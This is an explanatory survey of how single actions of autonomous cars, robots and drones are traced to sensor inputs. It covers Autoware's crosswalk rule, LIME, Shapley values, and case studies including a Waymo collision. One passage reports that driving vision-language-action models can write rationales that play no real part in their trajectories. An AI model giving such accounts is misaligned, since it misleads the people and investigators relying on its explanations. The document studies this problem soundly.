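# Local Explanations of Autonomous Controllers: Tracing a Robot's or Vehicle's Action to Its Sensor Data

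## What does it mean to explain one action of an autonomous machine?

The controller of a self-driving car or mobile robot turns sensor data, or an estimate of the machine's state, into an action many times a second. Someone may have written the controller by hand, an optimiser may compute it, or a network may have learned it from examples. A local explanation says why the machine took one action in one situation, such as why this car braked here or why that robot left its route. Researchers mostly find such explanations by changing part of the input, running the controller again and checking whether the action changes.

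A car braking at a pedestrian crossing is a good first example because the action is simple and nearly everyone who sees it will readily offer an explanation.

### From the camera to the brake

Autoware is an open-source perception-and-planning stack, a chain of programs that detect objects in raw sensor data, plan a path, and issue steering and braking commands. Its documentation is public, so anyone can follow the steps from sensor data to a braking command.

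Cameras supply images, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, supplies a three-dimensional cloud of points. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, detectors (many of them neural networks) pick out vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a later step merges the results of several detectors. A tracker gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. A prediction module then uses the shape of the map and the surroundings to estimate where each object may go next, with probabilities. The planner receives a list of objects with positions, speeds and likely paths instead of pixels.

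Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation describes the arithmetic that determines whether the car yields. The software finds the point where the car's path and the pedestrian's path would meet, then computes how long the car (time-to-collision, TTC) and the pedestrian (time-to-vehicle, TTV) would take to reach it. The car drives on if it would reach the point more than m₁ seconds before the pedestrian (TTC + m₁ < TTV), or if the pedestrian would reach it more than m₂ seconds before the car (TTV + m₂ < TTC). Otherwise it stops. With the margins in the documentation's example, m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 13, a car five seconds from the meeting point stops for a pedestrian who is six seconds from it, but drives on if the pedestrian is ten seconds away.

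The planner marks the stop by setting the trajectory's speed to zero in front of the crossing, according to a package description on ROS Index, a directory of robot software. A control module turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands. Apollo, another driving stack, also separates planning from control in this way.

### Three designs, and what an outsider can inspect

Autoware's default stack is an example of the modular design, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control. An engineer with the logs can read every message passed between them and see whether the object list contained a pedestrian, what path the prediction module assigned to that pedestrian, and which planning module sent the stop request. Each planning module also publishes a "planning factor", a record of why it stops, slows or turns the vehicle. Many mobile robots have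 a similar but shorter chain built around a costmap, a grid around the robot that marks which cells are free, which are blocked, and which the robot should avoid if possible.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that the modular design makes the origin of an error easy to find, but also passes errors forward, where they accumulate. The log can show that a detector reported a pedestrian, but not why, if the detector is a neural network.

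An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data directly to a planned trajectory. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* gives the example of VAD, which takes in six camera images and outputs trajectories. A monolithic network like this has no traffic-light or lane detector to query, because whatever it has learned about lights and lanes is in unlabeled internal features. An outsider has the input images and the output trajectory. With access to the software, the outsider can also feed in altered images and compare the results, and most methods for explaining such planners rely on such comparisons.

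The newest of the designs is the driving VLA, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is typical. It takes in images from several cameras at several moments, along with the car's recent motion. It then generates a short piece of reasoning and 64 waypoints at ten per second, which cover a little over six seconds of driving. NVIDIA presents the text as a human-readable rationale for the decision. But the text is itself an output of the network, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it had any part in producing the trajectory.

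In practice, the designs overlap. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast encoder, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects along with unlabelled features, with a vision-language model for slower reasoning about the scene. What counts as an "action" also varies. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists waypoints, curves of speed and turning, direct steering and pedal commands, and even words as possible outputs.

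### The basic terms

The TTC rule above is a global explanation of one module, because it describes the module's behaviour at any crossing. The local explanation of today's stop is that the car was five seconds away and the pedestrian six. Deriving the local explanation from the global one is trivial when the rule is hand-written, but nobody has the rule for a trained network, so researchers can only probe the network around the case they want to explain.

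Such probing can produce an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the action. The parts may be pixels, lidar points, detected objects or past states. Researchers commonly compute the scores using perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input made to see how the action changes. For example, they might paint the pedestrian out of the camera image and run the planner again.

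When an input is removed, a baseline value takes its place, such as grey pixels, free space in a costmap, or painted-in background. The choice of baseline can itself affect the controller's action. For example, a grey, person-shaped patch on a crossing is an odd input, and a network may plan to brake in response to it.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use removal to score a set of image regions in two ways. They measure sufficiency by keeping only those regions and checking how close the trajectory stays to the original, and necessity by removing only those regions and checking how far the trajectory moves. They want a set to score well on both, because one that scores well only on sufficiency may be redundant background, and a high score only on necessity may just mean that the planner reacts to any disturbance.

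A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate the controller, often only near one situation. For the braking car, it could be a weighted sum of a few yes-or-no facts (pedestrian present, light red, van parked by the kerb), and the weights would be the attribution. LIME, a general-purpose explanation method, works this way. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists surrogates among five main ways explanation techniques contribute to safe driving systems.

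A counterfactual is a changed version of the situation, used to ask what the controller would have done in it. For example, the same pedestrian might be walking away from the kerb. Only some perturbations produce counterfactuals. Blanking half a lidar scan doesn't, because a car is unlikely to meet that situation on the road.

These terms match what people want to know fairly well. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) draw on earlier work to say that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases led to different decisions. Attribution addresses the first question, and counterfactuals address the other two.

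### Convincing and wrong

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the controller computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have one without the other, and Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may choose and tune after-the-fact explanations to persuade people.

A plausible explanation of a car's action can be wrong. Suppose a passenger sees a pedestrian at the kerb and concludes that the car braked for the pedestrian. Autoware's crosswalk module could have planned a stop at the same place for several other reasons. It plans one if a slow or stationary vehicle beyond the crossing leaves too little room, even when there are no pedestrians. Operators can also enable a stop for parked vehicles that may block the view. Perception errors can cause a stop too. According to the documentation, the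 detector can mistake trees and poles for pedestrians, and tracking failures can make a "new" pedestrian appear suddenly in an unchanged scene. One can test the passenger's explanation by deleting the real pedestrian from the object list and running the planner again. If the planner still produces the stop, the pedestrian was not needed for it.

That is weaker than showing that she was irrelevant, because an action can have two causes at once. In the tutorial experiments in Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, a red light alone stops the car, and so does a pedestrian on the crossing while the light is green. If both were present, the car would still stop when only one was removed, so a naive removal test would give both a score of zero. The reasons on the stack's display can also change while the car stands still. When the tutorial adds a pedestrian in front of a car already waiting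 at a red light, the display first shows both reasons, but after a short while it may show only the traffic light. The later display could well be accurate, since the module eventually stops yielding to someone who stands still.

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model can supply its own plausible explanation for an action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so it will slow down. According to the paper, this sentence implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Both claims can be false even if the sentence describes the street accurately. In an experiment from the test suite *CausalDriveBench* (2026), giving the model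 rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical trajectories as long as it still had its camera images or motion history.

### Why a controller is harder to explain than an image classifier

Many explanation methods were first developed for image classifiers. A classifier takes one picture and gives each label a score, so a researcher can cover a dog's ear in the picture and see how much the score for "dog" falls. Three things make this harder to do with a car.

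The output is a continuous trajectory, with no single score to watch. Almost any change to the input will shift the waypoints a little, so instead of asking whether the action changed, we have to ask how much it changed and in what respect.

The inputs come from several sensors and include earlier data. Yang and colleagues work with planners that take six camera views at once, and other systems add lidar, radar and the car's own motion. Once the parked-vehicle stop in Autoware has selected a vehicle, the software keeps using that vehicle's last known state for a set period, even if the detector no longer finds it. The cause of the stop may therefore not appear anywhere in the current frame.

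The car's actions also change its later inputs. Braking alters the next camera image, and the pedestrian may step out because the car is slowing. Engineers call this setting closed loop. In an open-loop test, the recorded data stay fixed whatever the controller outputs, which makes experiments easy to run and repeatable but leaves out every consequence of the changed action. Such a test can show that removing the pedestrian removes the braking from this plan, but not where the car would have been three seconds later.

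For the first of these difficulties there is a standard workaround, which is to measure the distance between two trajectories. If a and b each have T waypoints, the average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between matching waypoints, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the end points:

$$\mathrm{ADE}(a,b)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-b_t\rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE}(a,b)=\lVert a_T-b_T\rVert$$

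A car travelling at 8 metres per second plans to brake evenly to a halt in four seconds. Its waypoints, at one-second intervals, lie 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres ahead. With the pedestrian painted out, the new plan keeps a constant speed, so the waypoints lie at 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres. The gaps between the two plans are 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres, which gives an average displacement error (ADE) of 7.5 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 16 metres.

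These measures are called "errors" because they usually compare a plan with the route a human driver took, which is how Yang and colleagues use ADE. Manalu and colleagues use both measures for the change between two trajectories from the same model, before and after an intervention. They caution that a larger value doesn't mean a worse or less safe plan. The measures also ignore direction, so a metre sideways towards a cyclist counts the same as a metre further along an empty lane. Because 7.5 metres means little without a point of comparison, Manalu and colleagues also report each change as a share of the change that follows when they blank the model's cameras completely.

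### Who asks, and what they need

An engineer wants to know which module or part of the input to fix and will accept a lot of technical detail to find out, while a passenger wants a short reason. In the passenger-facing list in Autoware's *Planning factors*, the entry for the braking case lists only obstacles on the crosswalk as the reason. Zablocki and colleagues report that too much information can make passengers anxious.

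Investigators arrive after a crash, and there may be no witness to ask. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone. They argue that it would help to have a record of what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on.

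Something close to Molly's case happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an unoccupied Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school braked but still struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), that its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB account relies on video from the school and the car, and leaves the probable cause open. Video can show when the car braked, but not which sensor reading or detection led the software to brake, so to an outsider Waymo's statement about the detection is plausible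 but unchecked.

The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is examining a different question, whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. An attribution for the moment of braking would be of limited use here, since the doubt concerns the seconds before the car braked. A counterfactual would be more relevant, such as whether the car would have approached more slowly if there had been more children on the pavement or a longer line of double-parked cars. Even with a faithful answer, people would still have to decide what speed was slow enough.

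## How do LIME and Shapley values assign a robot's action to its inputs?

Removing inputs one at a time can miss causes that are each enough to produce the action alone, like the red light and the pedestrian at the crossing. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used attribution methods, address this by removing inputs in many combinations and summarizing the results as one number per input. In their basic forms, both methods require only running the controller on altered inputs, without access to its internals, so they work on a hand-written planner as well as on a neural network.

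### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain classifiers of text and images. LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. In an image, these are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts are switched on. For the original input x, every entry in the list is one.

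LIME then draws many such lists at random. For each one it builds the altered input z, with grey in place of the missing patches, and runs the model f on it. Finally it fits a linear model g to the results:

$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

The weights w₁ to w_d are the attribution. Altered inputs that resemble the original count for more in the fit, because LIME multiplies each squared error by a closeness score π, which depends on the distance D from the original and a width σ that the user picks:

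$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The explanation is the model g that minimises this error plus a penalty Ω for complexity:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

In the paper's experiments, the penalty simply caps the number of parts that may have a nonzero weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of LIME. First, the choice of parts restricts what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, if the model is far from linear even close to the original input, no linear explanation will match it well, though the explanation's error on the samples gives a measure of how bad the match is.

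Each sample requires one run of the model. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. The random sampling also affects the explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in the fit.

For a robot, someone also has to choose the single number that the linear model predicts, such as speed, steering angle or distance from the intended route. The explanation covers only that quantity.

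### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a controller, treat the inputs as the team and the action as the winnings. Let v(S) be the controller's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. Now add the inputs one by one, note how much the output changes as each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For N inputs, making up the set F, the value of input i is

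$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that this rule guarantees, and no other rule has all four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none.
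- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same value.
- Dummy player: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if two outputs are added together, so are their values, and doubling an output doubles the values.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined Shapley values with LIME under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce a linear model over present and absent inputs, and that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for such a model. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the explained model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third conditions.

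Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. For M inputs, of which |z′| are present, the weight is

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weight given to a sample in the fit is infinite when all the inputs are present and when none are, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" calls the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

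Kernel SHAP takes its baseline values from a background dataset and averages the outputs, so its scores explain how the action differs from the average action over that data. LIME compares the action with a more local average. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's chance of crashing. Shapley values explain how the prediction differs from the average over all licensed drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers.

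### Two obstacles and one detour

Suppose a robot's route leads past a bin and a box, and an engineer runs the planner four times: with both objects present, with only the bin, with only the box, and with neither.

| Obstacles present | Distance of the path from the route |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m |
| Bin only | 0.4 m |
| Box only | 0.4 m |
| Both | 0.5 m |

Removing either obstacle while the other stays shortens the detour from 0.5 to 0.4 metres, so one-at-a-time removal credits each obstacle with 0.1 metres and leaves 0.3 metres unexplained. Shapley values instead average each obstacle's contribution over the two orders in which the obstacles can be added. An obstacle adds 0.4 metres when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, so each gets 0.25 metres, and together they account for the whole detour.

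A linear fit that weights the four rows equally also assigns 0.25 metres to each obstacle, with a constant of 0.075 metres. It predicts detours of 0.075, 0.325, 0.325 and 0.575 metres, so it misses every row by 0.075 metres. No linear model could get all four right, because the effect of one obstacle depends on whether the other is there. Kernel SHAP is exact for the first and last rows and 0.15 metres too low for the middle two.

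LIME's result depends heavily on its width setting, σ. If σ is so small that the row with neither obstacle hardly counts, the fit runs through the other three rows and each obstacle's weight drops to 0.1 metres. Intermediate widths give weights between 0.1 and 0.25 metres. Two engineers could correctly apply the same method to the same detour and report credits that differ by a factor of 2.5.

The bin and the box are largely redundant causes, since either alone produces most of the detour. The figure of 0.1 metres is how much the detour would shrink if someone took the bin away now. The figure of 0.25 metres is a fair share of the total and doesn't predict the effect of moving the bin. It also doesn't reveal the redundancy, because two obstacles that each added 0.25 metres regardless of the other would get the same scores. Detecting the redundancy requires computing the interaction, v(both)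 − v(bin) − v(box) + v(neither), which is −0.3 metres here and would be zero for independent obstacles.

An example in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) shows why an engineer would want the shared credit anyway. A self-driving vehicle turns right at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. Agent A follows the direction, and guesses if the direction is hidden. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and guesses otherwise. Both agents turn right every time when the whole sign is visible.

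The Shapley formula gives agent A's direction input 0.5 and its distance input 0, in units of the probability of turning right. It gives each of agent B's inputs 0.25. Removing one input at a time would give both of B's inputs zero, wrongly implying that the sign didn't affect the turn. But the Shapley formula requires specifying what the agent does when part of the sign is missing, which for a real network depends on the baseline value.

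### The number of runs, and redundancy in practice

Exact Shapley values need the output for every combination of inputs, which means 2^N outputs for N inputs. That is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Aas and colleagues think exact calculation stops being practical at about ten inputs. The usual alternative is to sample some of the orders in which inputs can be added and average each input's contribution over them.

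Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, estimated Shapley values for a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. They split each task into three to six phases and treated each of four inputs (two cameras, the arm's own state readings and the language instruction) as a separate block in each phase. The output they explained was whether the robot completed the task, rather than a single action. Sampling L orders of N blocks takes L(N+1) runs, so their 128 orders require 2,688 runs for a task with twenty blocks. In small artificial games where they could calculate the exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

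Kim and Park's results suggest that redundant inputs are common in practice. About 31% of pairs of blocks from different phases had a negative interaction. Among these pairs, having the later block raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the earlier block was intact and 0.082 when it wasn't. The second figure was bound to be higher because they had selected these pairs for their negative interaction. They got a better test by measuring 38 of the most redundant pairs again on fresh samples. The interaction was still negative on average, at −0.066, though less consistently from pair to pair.

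They also compared Shapley values with one-at-a-time removal. When they replaced the one to five top-ranked blocks and measured how often the robot failed, the two rankings' scores did not clearly differ (0.810 against 0.780). When they instead kept only the top-ranked blocks, the Shapley ranking scored 0.104 and one-at-a-time removal scored 0.017. Both scores are low because the arm seldom succeeds with so little information, but the gap is what one would expect if one-at-a-time removal underrates inputs that have a backup.

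### A mobile robot at a doorway

On a mobile robot, the inputs can be obstacles on a map, which are easier to interpret than pixels. Karalus, Halilovic and Lindner sketched this idea in *Explanations In, Explanations Out* (2021). In their scenario, a robot takes a detour to avoid crossing the line of sight of a person watching television. LIME marks the person's field of view in the robot's costmap as the reason for the detour, rather than the person's body or the personal space around it. The scenario was part of a research plan in which people would also correct the robot when its reasons were wrong.

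*Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN* (Halilović and Krivić, 2024) presented a fuller version, applying LIME to a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot's navigation software has two planners. A global planner draws a path to the goal, and a local planner repeatedly computes the next stretch, taking account of nearby obstacles. The local planner was Timed Elastic Band (TEB). According to the package description of ROS's *teb_local_planner*, it optimises the trajectory for travel time, distance from obstacles and compliance with the robot's motion limits.

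The steps follow LIME closely. An image-segmentation algorithm divides the local costmap into obstacle segments. LIME switches segments off by replacing them with free space, then passes each altered map to TEB along with the unchanged global path, robot outline and current velocities. The output is how far the new local path deviates from the global one, measured as the sum of the smallest point-to-point distances between them. Segments with positive weights push the robot off its global path and appear in green, while those with negative weights appear in red.

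Free space is a sensible baseline value, because the planner could well receive a costmap with one fewer obstacle. It works less well for walls, since deleting part of a wall leaves a gap that the planner may route the robot through.

Halilović and Krivić show three cases from their lab. In the first, the doorway is free, but the robot stands too close to the wall on its right. The explanation colors the right wall green and the left wall red. They interpret this as the two walls squeezing the robot into the doorway.

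In the second case, a chair blocks the doorway, and the robot stops and turns on the spot to try going left. In the explanation, the chair is green, and a wall is red because, without it, the planner could have found a connected path that deviated from the route. The weights explain how far the planned points lie from the global path, but a bystander would probably want to know why the robot stopped.

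In the third case, a table, a box and a wall form two doorways. A bin suddenly blocks the one on the robot's route, so the robot takes the other. Both obstacles in the explanation are green, the round one more strongly. Halilović and Krivić conclude that without the round obstacle the robot would have followed its route, and that without the rectangular one it would still have deviated, but less. These statements may be true, but the weights don't establish them. A LIME weight averages an obstacle's effect over many combinations of obstacles, so removing one obstacle from this scene can have a much larger or smaller effect than its weight, as with the bin and the box in the invented example. Running TEB once with only the round obstacle removed would show whether the robot then follows its route.

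The method needs a deterministic planner, one that always returns the same path for the same input. Halilović and Krivić leave planners that rely on random sampling to future work, because their paths could change by chance when a segment is removed, and LIME would then attribute the change to the obstacles. Averaging several runs per altered map could reduce this problem but would take several times as much computation.

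### A fast imitation of LIME

Even with TEB, LIME was too slow to use while the robot was moving. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of altered maps, and most of that time was spent running the planner. Using fewer altered maps makes the explanation worse, and even with a small number, LIME could not keep up with TEB, which computes a new path every 200 milliseconds.

Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to draw the explanations directly. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, which trains the first to make convincing copies. The input was a picture of the costmap with the robot and both paths drawn in, and the target image was LIME's coloured explanation. They used 240 pairs for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing.

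The trained network takes 0.25 seconds per explanation on average. At four explanations a second, it nearly keeps up with the planner, which is called five times a second. Operators can watch the colours on the map change as the robot drives.

Halilović and Krivić judged the results by eye. They saw blurred and duller colours, and for the blocked doorway, some of the less important wall segments were coloured differently than in LIME's version. They considered the distortions harmless and reported no numerical comparison with LIME, although the 60 test pairs would have allowed one.

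A more basic problem is that the network never queries the planner. LIME bases its weights on TEB's output for altered maps, whereas the GAN bases its colours on LIME's images for similar maps in the training set. If an engineer changed how close TEB lets the robot come to obstacles, LIME's next explanation could reflect the change, but the GAN's would change only if the new path looked different in the picture. Halilović and Krivić write that the procedure doesn't assume a particular planner but that the network may need retraining for each type of robot. Since all its training examples came from TEB, it seems safer to assume that a new planner would require retraining too. *Explainable Robot Navigation*, Halilovic's 2025 thesis summary, describes a combination of machine learning and symbolic reasoning and studies which explanations people prefer.

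### Shapley values for a drone

When the controller is a learned policy, SHAP treats the current state as the input and the action as the output. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually compute SHAP values for all states in one or more episodes to find out which inputs influence the policy's actions in general. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Nabil and Song (2020) did this over 20 simulated flights, but also explained single moments.

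He and colleagues' drone is controlled by a network that takes a depth camera image and six other readings, including the distance and angle to the goal and the drone's current speeds. The network outputs commands for forward speed, climb and turning. To explain these commands, they used Deep SHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values that needs access to the network's weights and computes all the scores in one backward pass. For the camera image, they scored the visual features the network extracts, then used the scores to combine the features' activation maps into a heat map.

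Deep SHAP compares the input with a single reference input. He and colleagues chose a depth image without obstacles and a drone that has just taken off, 70 metres from its goal and facing it. For this reference input, the network outputs a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second.

At the start of one flight, the drone slows down and turns right because it isn't facing the goal. At step 53 it slows down, climbs and turns right, this time because of the camera input, and the heat map highlights the edge of a large stone. The activation maps suggest that one feature responds to both edges of the stone and contributes most to the slowing, while another responds to its right edge with free space behind it and contributes to the turn. At step 89 the drone slows down, climbs and turns left, again because of the camera input.

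The choice of reference affects what these explanations mean. "Slow down" means slower than the reference command, so it can describe a drone that has just taken off and is barely moving. The reference also includes a slight right turn, so if the command were to fly straight, the explanation would attribute a small leftward difference to the inputs.

He and colleagues admit that some of their explanations make no sense, and note that the trained model isn't perfect. It reached the goal in about 75% of test flights. An odd explanation could be an accurate account of a network that behaves oddly, or an error of the approximation. They ran no fidelity test that would distinguish the two.

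Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, trained four simulated drones to fly through tunnels using only optic flow, the apparent motion of the surroundings across the field of view. SHAP gave the highest scores to the near edges of obstacles, where the flow changes abruptly, followed by regions where the flow was strong. The same pattern appeared in all four networks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Because the researchers took the absolute values of the scores, smoothed them and averaged them over the networks, the resulting maps show where the networks are sensitive but not whether a particular edge pushed the drone left or right.

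### A tree that runs beside a docking ship

SHAP takes a lot of computation, and LIME has to fit a new model for every action. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, instead fitted one surrogate model in advance for all situations. The surrogate approximates a neural network that docks a simulated ship. The network reads nine inputs, such as the distance to the berth, the heading error and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It sets the force and angle of two rotating thrusters and the force of a third, fixed one.

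A linear model tree asks a series of questions about single inputs, such as whether the distance to the berth is below some threshold, until it arrives at a leaf. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the outputs. Gjærum and colleagues first built a tree from randomly sampled states, then let the tree steer the ship and collected more data from the episodes in which it crashed. The final tree had 681 leaves. For an explanation, they take the formula in the current leaf, with its coefficients a and input values x, and compute each input's relative importance:

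$$I_f=\frac{a_f x_f}{\sum_j |a_j x_j|}$$

The tree produces its own actions, unlike the GAN that imitates LIME, so its fidelity is easy to measure. Over 1,000 episodes, its average error on the five outputs was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range. When it steered the ship itself, it crashed about 3% more often than the network. The tree also runs in real time alongside the network, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large gap between their outputs could alert a human overseer. The largest gaps appeared in episodes where the network failed, which are unfortunately the ones an investigator would most want explained.

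The importance formula has its own weaknesses. It leaves out the questions on the way to the leaf, even though the answer to one of them may be why the ship behaves differently now than it did a second ago. The explanations also change abruptly whenever the ship passes quickly from leaf to leaf, as they did for much of the middle of the example episode. And because the formula multiplies by the input's value, an input of zero gets zero importance, even though a heading error of zero may be the reason the thrusters are not turning the ship. For a linear model, Shapley values avoid this last problem by measuring each input from its average instead of from zero.

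### When the inputs depend on one another

Kernel SHAP fills in missing inputs without considering the inputs that are present. Aas and colleagues warn that this can give very wrong explanations when inputs depend on one another, even for a simple linear model. A robot's inputs nearly always depend on one another. Gjærum and colleagues raise the same objection to SHAP, and add that unrealistic samples are one reason a model's designer can fool both SHAP and LIME.

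*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) studies a small robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The network controlling the arm takes as input three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The joint angles determine the hand's position and, because the lever's base is fixed, both distances. To remove the joint angles, Kernel SHAP replaces them with angles from other moments but keeps the current distances, so the network's input describes an arm that couldn't exist.

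Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, distinguish three ways to fill in the missing inputs.

| Type of Shapley value | Where the missing inputs come from | What can earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (Kernel SHAP) | The background data, ignoring the inputs that are present | An input's direct effect on the output |
| Conditional | Cases in which the other inputs have the values observed now | Direct effects and anything correlated with them |
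| Causal | What would follow in the world if someone set the other inputs to their current values | Direct effects and effects through other inputs |

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. The causal method gives the season some of the credit because it affects the temperature, while the marginal method gives it none because the model never uses it. They prefer the causal answer because people tend to explain events by their root causes. They also report the opposing view of Janzing and colleagues, who argue that if the aim is to explain the algorithm, its inputs should be treated as separate from the real-world things they represent, which makes the marginal values the right ones.

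An engineer who wants to know which numbers the network used needs marginal Shapley values, while an investigator who wants to know which physical conditions led to the movement needs causal ones. A faithful explanation should give no credit to an input that the network ignores. Marginal values meet this standard, but computing them involves testing the network on inputs that no real arm could produce, and its behaviour on those inputs may be a poor guide to how it works on real ones.

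Remman and colleagues computed Kernel SHAP and Causal SHAP values for three moments on the real robot, as it pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. Kernel SHAP mostly gave more credit to the distances. While the arm was pulling, the distances made up over half of the total for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP shifted credit to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues find this more intuitive, because the network's commands move the joints and it is hard to control a joint without knowing its position.

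That argument shows only that causal SHAP's scores are plausible. The network could be relying mainly on the distances, in which case Kernel SHAP would be right and intuition wrong. Much of the shift also came from the causal ordering of the inputs that causal SHAP requires. Remman and colleagues put the joint angles above the distances, which they acknowledge is why the joint angles gained. They had to include the target angle in the ordering even though it neither affects nor depends on the other inputs, and the software made them treat the gripper as an effect of the joints. The lever's current angle came last, and at the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave it the lowest score overall. They call this result curious, since a robot about to grasp a lever presumably needs to know where the lever is.

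As a more modest solution, Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of inputs that depend on one another and reporting one score for the group. For the lever robot, the joint angles and distances would become a single input, the position of the arm, and much of the disagreement between the two methods would disappear. But an engineer could not tell from the combined score whether a bad movement came from a faulty joint sensor or a wrong distance.

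## How is a driving decision traced to camera pixels and lidar points?

A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 inputs. Computing exact Shapley values for that many inputs is infeasible, and removing one pixel rarely changes a plan noticeably. Researchers therefore use one of three shortcuts. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Attention methods read the weights that some networks assign to parts of the image as they run. Occlusion methods hide random patches of the image and average the results.

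### Gradients

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, calculates how the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Continuing the calculation back to the image gives the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ of the output F with respect to each pixel value xᵢ. A plain gradient map shows the size of these derivatives. It takes only one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's weights and a derivative for every step between pixel and output. As with LIME, F must be a single number.

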